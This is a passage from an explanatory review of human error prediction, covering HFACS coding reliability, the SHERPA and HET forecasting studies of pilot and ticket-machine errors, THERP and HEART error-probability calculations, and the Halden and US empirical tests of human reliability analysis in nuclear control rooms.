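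Hollnagel and colleagues concede even more, calling the two approaches complementary and saying that most adverse events are simple enough, or nearly so, for the familiar methods to work. They also expect little need for adjustment in well-engineered fields such as aviation, mining and manufacturing. If so, their objection to mapping errors is much stronger for places like emergency departments than for aviation.

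Nancy Leveson of MIT, who edited a book on resilience engineering with Hollnagel and Woods in 2006, argues in *Safety III* (2020) that what Hollnagel calls Safety-I has little or no resemblance to anything safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. Her argument seriously challenges his history of the field, but it doesn't defend error counts, since she favours a systems approach herself.

The bluntest critic, Cooper (2022), argues in *The Emperor has no clothes* that all the new school's methods are really Safety-I methods and that no peer-reviewed evidence shows they affect occupational safety. The demand for evidence is fair, and Safety-II's supporters need to meet it. Still, a lack of evidence for their methods doesn't show that error catalogues work better. The surgical checklist, a remedy in the older style, did well in eight hospitals but had no clear effect across Ontario.

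### Where the views part

These disagreements come down to six points:

- Defenders of taxonomies say that sorting errors into kinds helps us foresee the next one, while critics say it only tidies up the last.
- Reliability engineers put probabilities on human error, and Hollnagel and colleagues think that such numbers have an "illusory precision".
- Research on fatigue and bias supports the idea of predictable human error only if its findings carry over from the laboratory to professionals at work.
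- Schneier and Sanders assume that people often know when they are out of their depth, but professionals and their organisations may fail to notice many of their errors.
- Someone who knows the average error rate may or may not be able to pick out the particular cases that a professional will get wrong.
- AI errors look stranger than human ones, but it is a separate question whether they are harder to predict when both face the same tests.

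## Do error taxonomies foresee errors or only sort them?

A taxonomy may sort past errors well and still not help anyone foresee new ones, so the two uses need separate tests. To test sorting, researchers check whether people who classify the same error independently put it in the same category. To test foresight, they have analysts list the errors they expect, then check which ones happen. Researchers have mostly run the two tests on different taxonomies.

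### From Rasmussen's levels to HFACS

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen distinguished three levels at which people control what they do. A nurse using an infusion pump works at the skill level when she sets the usual dose with hardly a thought. She works at the rule level when an alarm sounds, she recognises air in the line and she follows the procedure she learned for it. She works at the knowledge level when the pump does something she has never seen, no procedure fits, and she has to reason from what she understands about pumps.

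The British psychologist James Reason tied kinds of error to these levels in his Generic Error-Modelling System (GEMS), published in 1990. Slips and lapses occur at the skill level, and mistakes occur at the other two, where someone may apply a rule that doesn't suit the situation or reason badly because they only partly understand the problem. Reason also proposed that a person who notices a problem looks first for a familiar rule and starts to reason only when no rule seems to fit.

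GEMS helps predict which error a person is likely to make, but not how often or when. When people's attention lapses, they tend to do whatever they do most often in those surroundings, and when they face a problem, they tend to use a rule that has often worked before. A nurse who usually sets the pump to 10 ml an hour is therefore more likely to set it to 10 by mistake than to 7.

Reason's Swiss cheese model of layered defences extends the search for causes to the organisation. Each slice is a layer of protection, each hole is a weakness in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Reason called the operator's error an active failure. Latent failures, such as a bad staffing policy, may be present for years before the accident. Ergai (2013) writes in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* that accident investigators had trouble using the model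 because Reason did not specify what the holes were.

Two American specialists in aviation safety, Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell, developed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). Its 19 categories fall into four tiers, which follow Reason's layers. The first tier, unsafe acts, covers what the operator did. The second covers the preconditions for those acts, such as fatigue, poor lighting or a confusing display, the third unsafe supervision, and the fourth the influence of the wider organisation.

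### One accident, tier by tier

In January 1992 an Airbus A320 descending towards Strasbourg in the dark flew into a mountain, and 87 of the 96 people on board died. Investigators could not establish the cause for certain, but thought the crew had probably confused two ways of commanding a descent. The pilots used the same knob to set either an angle in degrees or a speed in feet per minute, and a button switched between the two. They seem to have wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot descended at 3,300 feet per minute, about four times as fast as that angle required. The display would have read "-3.3" in angle mode and "-33" in speed mode.

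An analyst using HFACS starts by classifying the unsafe act. Forgetting to press the button is a skill-based error, misreading "-33" as "-3.3" is a perceptual error, and deliberately choosing a mode that turns out to be wrong is a decision error. The flight recorder can show what the autopilot did but not what the pilots were thinking, so the analyst has to guess even at this first step.

The preconditions are easier to classify. The shared knob and the similar displays belong under the technological environment, and the darkness belongs under the physical environment. An analyst could file both pilots' failure to catch the steep descent in time under communication, coordination and planning.

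Each pilot had fewer than 200 hours on the A320, so rostering them together could count as a planned inappropriate operation, the category in the supervision tier that includes improper staffing. The airline had not fitted the plane with a system that warns of approaching ground, an omission that belongs under resource management in the top tier. The manufacturer's choice to put both settings on one knob has no tier of its own and appears only as a condition the pilots faced.

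The finished classification fairly summarizes what went wrong and suggests several remedies, but it would not have shown beforehand that this flight was in danger. In *Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck*, Harris, Stanton and colleagues surveyed 46 pilots of another automated airliner, which they call Aircraft X. Four pilots (8.7%) said they had once believed they were descending in one of these two modes when they were in the other. Investigators rarely apply HFACS to flights like theirs, because there was no accident to classify.

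### How well coders agree

Ergai ran the largest test of agreement. She recruited 125 safety professionals from two-day training workshops on HFACS and had them classify 95 short statements of causes from accident reports in several industries, five for each HFACS category. Two weeks later, 59 of them classified the statements again.

Her main measure was Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. An alpha of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. By convention, values of 0.8 or more count as reliable, and values from 0.67 up to 0.8 support only tentative conclusions.

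| HFACS tier | Categories | Agreement between coders on the tier | Coders' agreement with themselves after two weeks | Agreement between coders on single categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | 5 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.46–0.76 |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | 7 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.63–0.82 |
| Unsafe supervision | 4 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.49–0.82 |
| Organisational influences | 3 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.62–0.80 |

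Coders therefore agreed fairly well about whether a cause lay with the operator or management, but less well about what the operator had done wrong. Agreement was lowest for decision error, at 0.46, and only 0.56 for skill-based error. Coders often confused the two. For one statement, 66% chose decision error and 31% chose skill-based error.

Skill-based errors are roughly slips and lapses, and decision errors are roughly mistakes. The two need different remedies, so analysts who disagree about how to classify an error may give different advice after the same accident.

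It also weakens the most useful general finding from HFACS. In most of the industries that Ergai reviews, including aviation, rail and mining, skill-based errors are the most common unsafe act, and decision errors come second in many of them. A safety manager could reasonably expect next year's accidents to follow the same pattern. But if coders can't reliably tell the two categories apart, neither share is very precise.

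Ergai's test was also easier than real work, because somebody had already extracted the causes from the reports and reduced each to a sentence. A 2017 *Letter to the Editor* reports, from a review of the published reliability studies, that some found acceptable agreement and others did not. It attributes the poor results partly to untrained coders, altered versions of HFACS, small numbers of accidents, and studies that asked coders to identify the causes before classifying them. The last is a strange criticism, because someone has to identify the causes in any real investigation. The letter's answer, in effect, is that HFACS users usually code causes that an investigation has already found. If so, good agreement between them does not show whether the investigators found the right causes.

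The people who tested HFACS were often its developers. Ergai quotes an early complaint about this, and Wiegmann and Shappell, who developed HFACS, co-authored the journal version of her study (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016). The paper concluded that HFACS was reliable but that training could be better.

Agreement among analysts in hospitals is middling. In *Coding Human Factors Observations in Surgery*, by Cohen, Wiegmann and colleagues, three trained analysts classified problems seen during heart operations. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.635 in one study and 0.642 in the other. In *Proactive Safety Management in Trauma Care*, by Cohen, Cabrera and colleagues, three analysts classified 1,137 disruptions to the care of 65 trauma patients, with a kappa of 0.680. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* reports low agreement on categories in military air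 traffic control, among both controllers and human-factors specialists, and raises doubts about the reliability of HFACS in small organisations.

The hospital studies have one advantage over accident reports, which is that they classify disruptions observers recorded during ordinary work, including those that did no harm. A hospital could in principle use these records to compare the disrupted cases that ended badly with those that didn't, but the studies measure only whether the analysts agreed.

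### Methods built for forecasting

Some methods start from the task rather than from an accident. The Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA) dates from 1986 and was originally meant for the nuclear and petrochemical industries. An analyst breaks a job down into its smallest steps and classifies each one as an action, a check, information retrieval, communication or a selection between options. Each type has a short list of possible errors. An action, for instance, can be mistimed, left out, or done in the wrong direction or to the wrong object.

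The analyst then decides which of these errors are credible at that step. For each credible error, she notes the consequences, whether the operator could recover, and a remedy. She also rates its likelihood and seriousness as low, medium or high.

Aviation researchers later developed a simpler method for cockpits, the Human Error Template (HET). The analyst considers the same twelve error modes at every step, whatever the type of behaviour. For example, a pilot approaching to land might have to turn the speed knob to slow the plane from 210 to 190 knots. The right-hand column gives the share of the 46 pilots surveyed by Harris and colleagues who said they had made each kind of error on Aircraft X.

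| Error mode | What it would mean at this step | Pilots who had done it |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to execute | Forgets to change the speed | |
| Executes incompletely | Dials in 190 but doesn't activate it | |
| Executes in the wrong direction | Turns the knob the wrong way, so that the plane would speed up | 39.1% |
| Executes the wrong task | Pushes the knob when it needs a pull, or the reverse | 26.1% |
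| Repeats the task | Sets 190 twice, which does no harm | |
| Uses the wrong interface element | Turns the heading knob, so that the plane would change course | 78.3% |
| Executes too early | Slows down before it is time to do so | |
| Executes too late | Stays fast for too long | |
| Executes too much | Dials down to 180 | |
| Executes too little | Stops at 200 | |
| Misreads information | Reads the wrong speed on the display | |
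| Other | Anything else | |

The published list omits errors that two or fewer pilots reported, so a blank doesn't mean that nobody had made that error. Some entries could also go in another row. For example, pushing a knob that needs a pull could equally count as executing an action in the wrong direction.

The analyst makes the forecast when she decides which of the template's modes to rule out. The template alone is not a forecast, because its twelfth mode is "other" and any pilot error would fit it. If she keeps the heading knob error but rules out a repeated setting, she makes a claim about this cockpit that could be false.

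Harris and colleagues publish a short extract from a SHERPA analysis of the same step. It correctly includes both turning the wrong knob and turning the right knob the wrong way. But it rates both errors as medium likelihood, although twice as many pilots had made the first as the second.

### The sensitivity index

Researchers score such forecasts by hits and false alarms, as in the radiology example, but they count kinds of error instead of scans. An error that occurs without having been predicted is a miss, and one that the analyst struck out and that didn't occur is a correct rejection. The sensitivity index is the mean of the hit rate and one minus the false-alarm rate:

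SI = ½ × [hits ÷ (hits + misses) + 1 − false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct rejections)]

For example, Harris and colleagues pooled all their analysts' predictions and counted 52 hits, 5 misses, 4 false alarms and 179 correct rejections. The hit rate is 52 ÷ 57, or 0.912. The false-alarm rate is 4 ÷ 183, or 0.022, so the correct-rejection rate is 0.978. The index is the average of 0.912 and 0.978, which is 0.945.

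For a yes-or-no forecast, the index equals the AUC, so an analyst who guesses, or who predicts that every possible error will occur, scores 0.5. An index of 0.7 is therefore two-fifths of the way from guessing to perfection, not 70% of the way.

### Chocolate bars and train tickets

The first tests of SHERPA were on machines that anyone can use. In *Error by design*, Stanton and Baber asked three groups of 36 undergraduates to predict the errors people would make when buying a 24p chocolate bar from a vending machine with a 50p coin. All three groups had a lecture and a video on human error. One group then relied on its own judgement, the second learned SHERPA, and the third learned TAFEI, which maps the machine's possible states and looks for wrong moves that the machine would allow. The researchers compared the predictions with the nine kinds of error seen in 75 purchases by people who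 didn't know they were being watched.

Both structured methods, SHERPA and TAFEI, beat unaided judgement. SHERPA's users correctly predicted the most errors, but they also had more false alarms than TAFEI's. Stanton and Baber explain that beginners with SHERPA tend to err on the side of caution, and warn that too many false alarms could ruin the method's credibility. In a second experiment, 25 students used SHERPA on three occasions, and 36 used TAFEI. Students' results correlated only moderately between occasions, at 0.4 to 0.6.

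Expert analysts did better in an earlier study of ticket machines on the London Underground. With SHERPA they predicted 12 kinds of error, of which nine occurred, and with TAFEI they predicted ten, all of which occurred. But only two analysts took part.

The ticket machines also provide some of the best evidence that human errors are limited in kind. Observers watched more than 300 purchases. They saw 90% of the kinds of error within the first 20 purchases, and no new kind after 75. People who call human mistakes familiar seem to have this sort of knowledge in mind, and here counts support it. But buying a ticket takes a minute and has few steps, and most professional work offers many more ways to go wrong.

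### Predicting pilots' errors

The cockpit study used a harder task, an automatic approach and landing at New Orleans in Aircraft X, which the researchers divided into 22 subtasks. Eight people with engineering training but no background in aviation or human factors learned SHERPA, watched the landing on Microsoft's flight simulator, studied photographs of the controls, and predicted the errors pilots would make. Four weeks later they repeated the exercise.

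Meanwhile the researchers sent a 70-item questionnaire to pilots who flew the plane for three British airlines. Each item described an error, and the pilots said whether they had ever made it and whether they knew a colleague who had. The 46 who replied had flown 6,832 hours on average, and together they reported 57 kinds of error.

The analysts' average index rose only from 0.68 on the first attempt to 0.71 on the second, because they caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. According to the counts that Harris and colleagues publish for each analyst, the average hit rate rose from 55% to 65% and the average false-alarm rate from 19% to 22%. The analysts had more hits partly because they had learned to recognize errors better and partly because they predicted more of them. In an earlier study, practice had reduced false alarms and left hits about the same.

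Analysts with the same index score can differ widely in how many errors they predict and how many false alarms they raise. On the second attempt, two analysts both scored 0.76. One predicted 98 of the 104 errors on the scoring list but raised 116 false alarms, while the other predicted 71 and raised 42. An engineer who fixed every predicted error would waste more than half of her work on the first analyst's list and a little over a third on the second's.

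Harris and colleagues argue that extra false alarms are "perfectly acceptable" in a safety-critical industry if correct predictions rise with them. That is reasonable if an engineer can rule out a false alarm in a few minutes, but much less so if each one leads to a redesign. Stanton, who worked on both studies, was more worried about false alarms in *Error by design*.

### Pooling the analysts

Harris and colleagues report that combining analysts' lists raised the index from about 0.6 or 0.7 to about 0.9, but these figures aren't comparable because the researchers must have counted the pooled predictions differently. They counted an error as predicted if at least one analyst had predicted it, so the pool should have at least as many false alarms as any one analyst. Yet one analyst alone had 86 false alarms on the first attempt, and the pooled table contains four. The individual tables also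 list 104 errors that occurred, while the pooled table lists 57.

The benefit of pooling analysts' predictions depends on how many votes a prediction needs. Suppose eight independent analysts each have a hit rate of 55% and a false-alarm rate of 19%, as on the first attempt. If one vote is enough, the pool catches 99.8% of the errors, but it also raises a false alarm on 81% of the things that don't go wrong, and its index falls to 0.59, below that of a typical member. If a prediction needs three votes, the pool catches 91% of the errors with false alarms on 18%, and its index is about 0.87. Real analysts with the same training will tend to share blind spots, so they would gain less from pooling.

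Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2009), in *Predicting pilot error*, pooled predictions across several analysts and four methods, including SHERPA and HET. The pooled predictions did better than three of the methods used alone, but not better than HET. They recommend using several methods together, but their result supports using HET alone at least as strongly.

In 2006, *Predicting design induced pilot error using HET (human error template)*, by Stanton, Harris and colleagues, had already found that HET outperformed the same three methods when predictions were compared with errors that pilots had reported. The team that designed HET also ran that test. In the SHERPA paper, largely the same team had called SHERPA the best technique then available. Sidney Dekker, whose criticism of error counts is discussed in the previous section, helped develop HET, so he seems to have had no objection to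 predicting errors that a design makes likely.

### What the pilots' answers can support

These studies had only narrow success, but they are better evidence of foresight than anything HFACS offers, because the analysts committed to a list of predicted errors that the pilots' answers could contradict.

The questionnaire recorded whether an error had ever happened, so a slip that one pilot had made once in 10,000 hours counted as much as turning the heading knob, which 78% had done. The analysts rated each error's likelihood, but the index does not use these ratings. A score of 0.7 therefore measures how well analysts foresee which errors are possible in practice, but not how well they foresee error rates.

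The number of hits and false alarms also depends on how many pilots reply. If 46,000 pilots had answered instead of 46, somebody would probably have made nearly every error on the analysts' lists, and most of the false alarms would have become hits. Some misses would also have appeared, as pilots reported errors the analysts had not listed. The observers at the ticket machines largely avoided this problem because they kept watching until they saw no new errors.

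The researchers based the questionnaire on the same task breakdown that they gave the analysts. They added items from orientation flights and interviews, and left space for other errors, but pilots are more likely to report an error they see described than one they have to recall unprompted. Errors that don't fit any step in the breakdown are therefore likely to be missing from both the predictions and the record, so they wouldn't count as misses. Pilots also can't report errors they didn't notice.

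Finally, these results all come from one routine landing. The analysts were novices, which probably lowered the scores, and the ticket-machine study suggests that experienced analysts might do better. But the scores may not hold up in an emergency, when the crew has to work at Rasmussen's knowledge level and the task breakdown no longer describes what they are doing. SHERPA and HET work best where the correct steps are known in advance, which is also where most slips and lapses occur.

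### Use in certification

The cockpit studies had a practical purpose. In 1996 a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommended that certification of a new airliner include evaluating how likely its flight deck design was to cause errors. Harris and colleagues wanted a method for this that test pilots and design teams could use without being specialists in human factors.

Europe added section 25.1302 to its standards for large aircraft in 2007, and the United States did the same in 2013. The section requires manufacturers to give crews the means, as far as practicable, to manage the errors that can reasonably be expected in service. It excludes malicious acts and errors of skill in manual flying. It doesn't prescribe SHERPA, HET or any other method, so a manufacturer may rely on simulator trials or its own analysis instead.

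The rule thus assumes that manufacturers can foresee kinds of error, but it doesn't require them to estimate how often each will occur. Harris and colleagues chose to identify errors without estimating their probability, partly because of scepticism in the industry. They cite FAA guidance from 1988 that described reliable estimates of the probability of crew error as impossible. Nuclear engineers, however, had by then been calculating such probabilities for control-room staff for more than a decade.

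## Are the estimated probabilities of human error right?

Nuclear engineers wanted such probabilities because they calculate the risk of a whole plant, which depends partly on its operators. A probabilistic risk assessment starts from a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and traces the further failures that could lead to reactor core damage. These include human errors as well as failures of pumps and valves. Human reliability analysis (HRA) estimates the probabilities of the human errors. Dawson (2007), in a master's thesis comparing three HRA methods, calls HRA an important part of the assessments that demonstrate the safety of American nuclear sites.

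Suppose a pipe breaks once in 200 years of operation. The core then overheats if a backup pump fails to start, which happens once in 1,000 attempts, or if the crew doesn't respond in time, which the analysts also estimate at once in 1,000. Overheating would occur about once in 100,000 years, and the crew would account for half of the risk. An assessment that left out crew error would in effect assume that the crew never fails.

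### How THERP and HEART produce a number

The best-known early method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Alan Swain developed it at Sandia National Laboratories, and in 1983 he and Guttmann wrote its handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009), a report for HSE, describes how it works. The analyst breaks a task into small elements, such as reading a gauge or turning a switch, and looks up a nominal human error probability (HEP) for each in the handbook's tables. She adjusts these for performance-shaping factors, such as stress or a badly laid-out panel, and for the influence of one error on the next. Then she draws a tree that branches into success and failure at each element, including the chances to notice and correct an error, and adds up the probabilities of the paths that end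 in failure.

If every human error probability (HEP) is 0.01 or less, an analyst can add the HEPs of the main failures. For three elements with HEPs of 0.003, 0.001 and 0.006, the sum is 0.010 and the exact answer is 0.00997. Adding them introduces little error, so the accuracy of the result depends on the tables that supply the HEPs. Bye (2018) says in *Informing HRA by Empirical Data, Halden Reactor Project Lessons Learned* that much of the data behind the tables came from other industries, and that researchers spent a good deal of the 1980s checking whether it held in nuclear plants.

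THERP can take a lot of time and staff. The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which J. C. Williams of Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board introduced in 1985, is much quicker. The analyst assigns the whole task to one of nine generic types, each with its own nominal HEP. She then goes through 38 error-producing conditions and picks those that apply. Each has a maximum effect, which is the most that it can multiply the HEP by. Since conditions are seldom as bad as they could be, she also judges what proportion of the maximum applies, from 0 to 1. The multiplier for each condition is

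(maximum effect − 1) × proportion + 1

Bell and Holroyd work through an example in which an operator has to restore a system to its original state by following procedures, with some checking. The nominal human error probability for this type of task is 0.003. The analyst finds three error-producing conditions. The operator is inexperienced, has to unlearn one technique and apply its opposite, and underestimates the risk.

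| Error-producing condition | Maximum effect | Assessed proportion | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperience | 3 | 0.4 | 2 × 0.4 + 1 = 1.8 |
| Opposite technique | 6 | 1.0 | 5 × 1.0 + 1 = 6.0 |
| Misperception of risk | 4 | 0.8 | 3 × 0.8 + 1 = 3.4 |

The human error probability is 0.003 × 1.8 × 6.0 × 3.4 = 0.11, so the operator can be expected to fail about one time in nine. Bell and Holroyd give a range of 0.07 to 0.58 around this figure, but if the nominal range is 0.0008 to 0.009, the same multipliers give 0.03 to 0.33. If the product is more than 1, the analyst enters 1.

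The nominal value and the maximum effects come from HEART, but the analyst chooses the proportions, and the method has no rule for setting inexperience at 0.4. A colleague who set the three proportions at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4 would get 0.04 for the same operator and job. Bell and Holroyd also warn that the task description already implies some conditions, so an analyst may count them twice, and that two assessors could arrive at very different HEPs.

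### Errors that follow from other errors

Both calculations become harder when a task gives people more than one chance to fail. Say an operator misreads a gauge once in 100 readings, and a colleague who checks the readings misses one mistake in 100. If the two failures are independent, a wrong reading gets through once in 10,000 readings. But the colleague may trust the operator, or may be looking at the same badly lit gauge. If he misses half of the operator's mistakes, a wrong reading gets through once in 200 readings, 50 times as often.

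HRA analysts call this dependence. SPAR-H, a simpler method that the NRC developed partly from THERP and HEART, uses THERP's model of dependence, with five levels from zero to complete. The analyst chooses a level by asking whether the same crew performs both actions, how close together the actions are in time and place, and whether new cues appear in between. The basic version of HEART doesn't model dependence.

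The choice of level can affect the estimated risk more than any of the nominal HEPs. In the gauge example, halving the operator's error rate would halve the estimate, whereas the assumption about his colleague changes it by a factor of 50.

### Kirwan's test

In 1997 Barry Kirwan and colleagues published a test of three methods, THERP, HEART and JHEDI (a quick screening method for nuclear plants). According to Bell and Holroyd, 30 human reliability practitioners, ten per method, each estimated the human error probabilities for 30 tasks. Only the researchers knew the true values.

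The estimates correlated significantly with the true values for all three methods, and no method outperformed the others. *Estimating the impact of label design*, a study that applies HEART to drug labels, reports that on average 72% of estimates fell within a factor of ten of the true value, with a range of 60–87%. The estimates of 23 of the 30 practitioners correlated significantly with the true values. Bell and Holroyd call the test independent, though Kirwan had developed JHEDI himself. Two of his other studies, from 1988 and 2000, had similar results.

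These results show that the methods' estimates are informative about how likely people are to fail. But counting an estimate as precise when it is within a factor of ten of the true value is a loose standard. The estimate of 0.11 in the HEART example would count as precise whether the operator in fact failed once in 90 attempts or every time. If the true values in a test were spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 1 in 10,000 and certainty, someone who answered "1 in 100" to every question would score 50%. Even so, more than a quarter of the practitioners' estimates were wrong by more than a factor of ten.

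The practitioners in Kirwan's study estimated error probabilities for single tasks. In a nuclear accident, a whole crew has to work out what is happening and respond while the plant's condition changes, and for many years nobody had compared the predictions of human reliability analysis (HRA) for such situations with what crews do.

### Fourteen crews at Halden

*The International HRA Empirical Study*, published by the NRC in 2014, reports the first major comparison of predictions with crews' performance. It took place at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, which has a full-scale simulator of a pressurised-water reactor's control room. Fourteen licensed crews, who operate two units at the same plant, handled simulated accidents there. Thirteen teams of analysts from regulators, industry and research institutes received detailed descriptions of the accidents and predicted how the crews would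 do. The teams produced 14 analyses, using methods that included THERP, HEART and SPAR-H.

In this blind design, the crews had no prior knowledge of the accidents, the staff who analysed their performance didn't see the predictions, and the group that assessed the predictions reviewed them before learning what the crews had done. The predictions were therefore true forecasts, whereas most of what investigators know about human error was learned after the fact.

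The organisers defined 15 human failure events across two kinds of accident, each with a basic and a complex version. A human failure event is a crew's failure to do something required, usually within a time limit. Nine of the events concerned a ruptured tube in a steam generator, where the reactor's hot water heats a separate circuit to make steam. When a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into the steam circuit, and the crew must identify the damaged generator, isolate it, cool the reactor and reduce its pressure. In the basic version, radiation alarms on the steam side go off almost at once. According to the NRC's summary, all 14 crews identified and isolated the right generator.

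In the complex version, a steam line broke at the same moment and the radiation indications on the steam side failed. The task and the definition of failure were the same, but 7 of the 14 crews failed. Bye explains that the procedures did not fit the situation well enough. Most of the crews that succeeded reached the right procedure by working out what had happened from the rising water level in one generator, rather than by following the procedure's written entry conditions.

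Another pair of events shows how much a single instrument can matter. In both, a relief valve that the crew had used to lower the pressure stayed partly open, and the crew had five minutes to order a second valve behind it closed. The seven crews whose indicator correctly showed the relief valve as open all gave the order in time, while the seven whose indicator showed it as closed all failed to.

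The remaining six events concerned a total loss of feedwater, the water that the steam generators boil. If the crew can't restore it, they have to "bleed and feed", which means opening valves to release hot water from the reactor and pumping in cold. The procedure tells them to start when the level in two of the three generators drops below 12%. In the complex version, two of the three gauges stuck a little above 12% while the generators were empty, so a crew that took the procedure literally would never have started.

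### How the predictions did

Fourteen crews is a large sample for a simulator study but a very small one for measuring rare failures. Crews who fail 1% of the time would have an 87% chance of succeeding all 14 times, and crews who fail once in 100,000 times would almost certainly do so. Fourteen successes therefore can't distinguish the two rates. Frequent failures are much more informative. Seven failures in 14 put the true rate at roughly 30–70%, so an analyst who predicted 5% was plainly wrong. This means the study tests predictions well for hard tasks but badly for easy ones, which account for most of the estimates that matter in a real risk assessment.

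The analysts disagreed widely about the same events. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance*, a paper on this study and its American successor, leaves out the highest and lowest estimate for each event and finds that the rest still differed by a factor of about 30 to 100 for the tube rupture and about 10 for the loss of feedwater. The teams made the feedwater predictions after discussing the earlier results, so they may have learned from them, or the feedwater events may have been easier to model.

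On the hardest tasks, the predictions were too optimistic. Most teams recognized the worst events and gave them their highest HEPs, but many of the estimates were still below the range consistent with the crews' failures. The NRC found two likely reasons. Some analysts had hardly considered whether the crew would understand what was going on. Others had described the difficulties correctly but not accounted for them in the HEPs.

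The rankings were also unreliable. In many cases, mostly in the tube-rupture accidents, an analysis gave a higher HEP to a task that the crews found easier. In some analyses, the HEPs for events that every crew handled and events that most crews failed differed by less than a factor of ten. No method's estimates were consistently too high or too low. This matters because regulators sometimes use a method they believe to be cautious to decide which human actions they can safely ignore. The NRC concluded that the methods it tested may all be unsuitable for this.

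The teams' estimates of dependence, meaning how much one failure changes the chance of another, were wrong in the other direction. The organisers set a second deadline, 25 minutes after the generators dried out, for crews that had not started bleed-and-feed by then. Every crew that missed the first deadline went on to start bleed-and-feed before the core would have been damaged, although most teams had followed normal practice and assumed that a crew that had failed once was more likely to fail again. As time passed, the crews saw more signs that the gauges were wrong. Standard practice doesn't allow for a first failure that makes a second one less likely, and no team predicted this.

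This is also why "7 of 14 failed" does not mean a 50% chance of a nuclear accident. The organisers made the complex scenarios unusually difficult and set stricter limits than a real risk assessment often would. Several crews that failed by the study's definition still brought the plant under control.

The analysts were better at describing what could go wrong than at estimating its probability. Some newer methods, such as ATHEANA and the French MERMOS, ask the analyst to describe how a crew might fail instead of scoring a list of performance-shaping factors. According to the NRC, these descriptions often matched what the crews did. But the teams that wrote them did not produce consistently better probability estimates, because the methods rely on expert judgement to turn a description into a probability.

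### Why an average crew may not exist

The crews also differed from each other far more than the analysts expected. HRA methods commonly assume that good emergency procedures will lead trained crews through much the same steps, and most estimate the HEP for one representative crew. At Halden, crews took different routes through the same procedures, moved at different speeds and divided up the work differently. An early choice changed the state of the plant, and so what the crew saw next.

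Some of what the operators did is hard to capture in a table of error rates. They skipped steps even though they were signing them off one by one. Some followed an instruction literally even though they understood that it worked against their goal, for example by waiting until conditions had worsened enough to meet the written criterion. In a later Halden experiment described by Bye, crews who thought beyond the procedures and consulted each other well were faster at diagnosing complex accidents, but not textbook ones. Routine drills may therefore be a poor way to predict which crews will struggle in an unusual emergency.

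The study's best-known result, seven failures in 14, could therefore mean either that each crew had an even chance of failing or that half the crews would nearly always fail and the other half hardly ever. Each crew met the complex accident only once, so the data don't show which is true. The difference matters because the plant should fix the procedure in the first case but might do better to retrain particular crews in the second.

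Bye and his colleagues had expected it to be easy to say why a crew failed, but they found it difficult. A poor procedure, a broken sensor and a gap in training often contributed together, and better training could usually have made up for the other two. This is a problem for any method that gives each condition its own multiplier. HEART, for example, multiplies the factor for inexperience by the factor for misperception of risk, as though their effects were independent. The Halden results suggest that a bad procedure might barely affect a well-trained crew but greatly affect a badly trained one.

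### Same method, different analysts

At Halden, nearly every method had only one team, so nobody could tell whether the method or the team was at fault for a bad prediction. A method that works only for some teams is of limited use. While the Halden work was under way, Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues (2008) argued in *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* that a valid method must give accurate results consistently, across situations and competent teams.

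The US HRA Empirical Study was designed to separate the two effects. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes how nine teams made predictions for four crews at an American plant's training simulator. Two teams used ATHEANA, two used SPAR-H, two used ASEP (a shortened THERP), two used a method from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), and the ninth used a hybrid. This time the analysts could visit the plant, watch a crew in training and interview the instructors.

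| Failure event | Crews that failed | How the predictions did |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the coolant pumps and start a backup before their seals overheat, amid many unrelated alarms | 4 of 4 | Too low with every method except ASEP |
| Isolate a ruptured steam generator when other water flows hide the leak | 3 of 4 | Too low with several methods |
| Start bleed-and-feed within 45 minutes although a gauge shows a false flow of water | 0 of 4 | Estimates spread over a factor of 10 to 30 |
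| Isolate a ruptured steam generator with no complications | 0 of 3 | All teams ranked it easiest, but estimates spread over a factor of about 1,000 |

Most teams ranked the tasks by difficulty correctly, apart from some confusion between the two hardest, and estimates from teams that used the same method were usually within a factor of ten of each other. This was better than at Halden. Liao and colleagues suggest that some analysts had learned from the first study, that the plant visits helped, and that analysts may be better at predicting crews from their own country. The hardest task again surprised many of the analysts.

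The last row is the most troubling for risk assessment, because it describes an ordinary accident and a well-trained response. Everyone agreed that crews would rarely fail, but their estimates spanned three orders of magnitude. Liao and colleagues attribute this to a lack of consensus about the baseline HEP when conditions are good. A test of four crews could not show which estimates were right, and even 400 crews would be too few.

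A fifth event never arose, because it applied only if the reactor shut itself down before the crew did so by hand, and every crew acted first. The teams agreed best on this event, with eight of the nine estimates well within a factor of ten and two identical. Close agreement among analysts is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

Liao and colleagues traced much of the disagreement between analysts using the same method to decisions that the guidance left open. One analyst gave the crew credit for noticing and correcting a mistake, while another left out that credit to be on the safe side. Analysts also had to decide how many procedure steps to include when estimating how long the crew would need. Some methods derive the HEP from the time to spare, so a small change in that time can produce a large change in the HEP. One team got a very low HEP because it had misunderstood the definition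 of the failure. Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016) say in *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*, the NRC's full report, that the two studies largely agreed on the strengths and weaknesses of the methods.

### IDHEAS and SACADA

The NRC and EPRI responded with a new method, the Integrated Decision-tree Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS). They wanted to combine the stories of the newer methods with the more repeatable arithmetic of the older ones, mainly to reduce the variation between results. A version for accidents at plants running at power came out in 2017.

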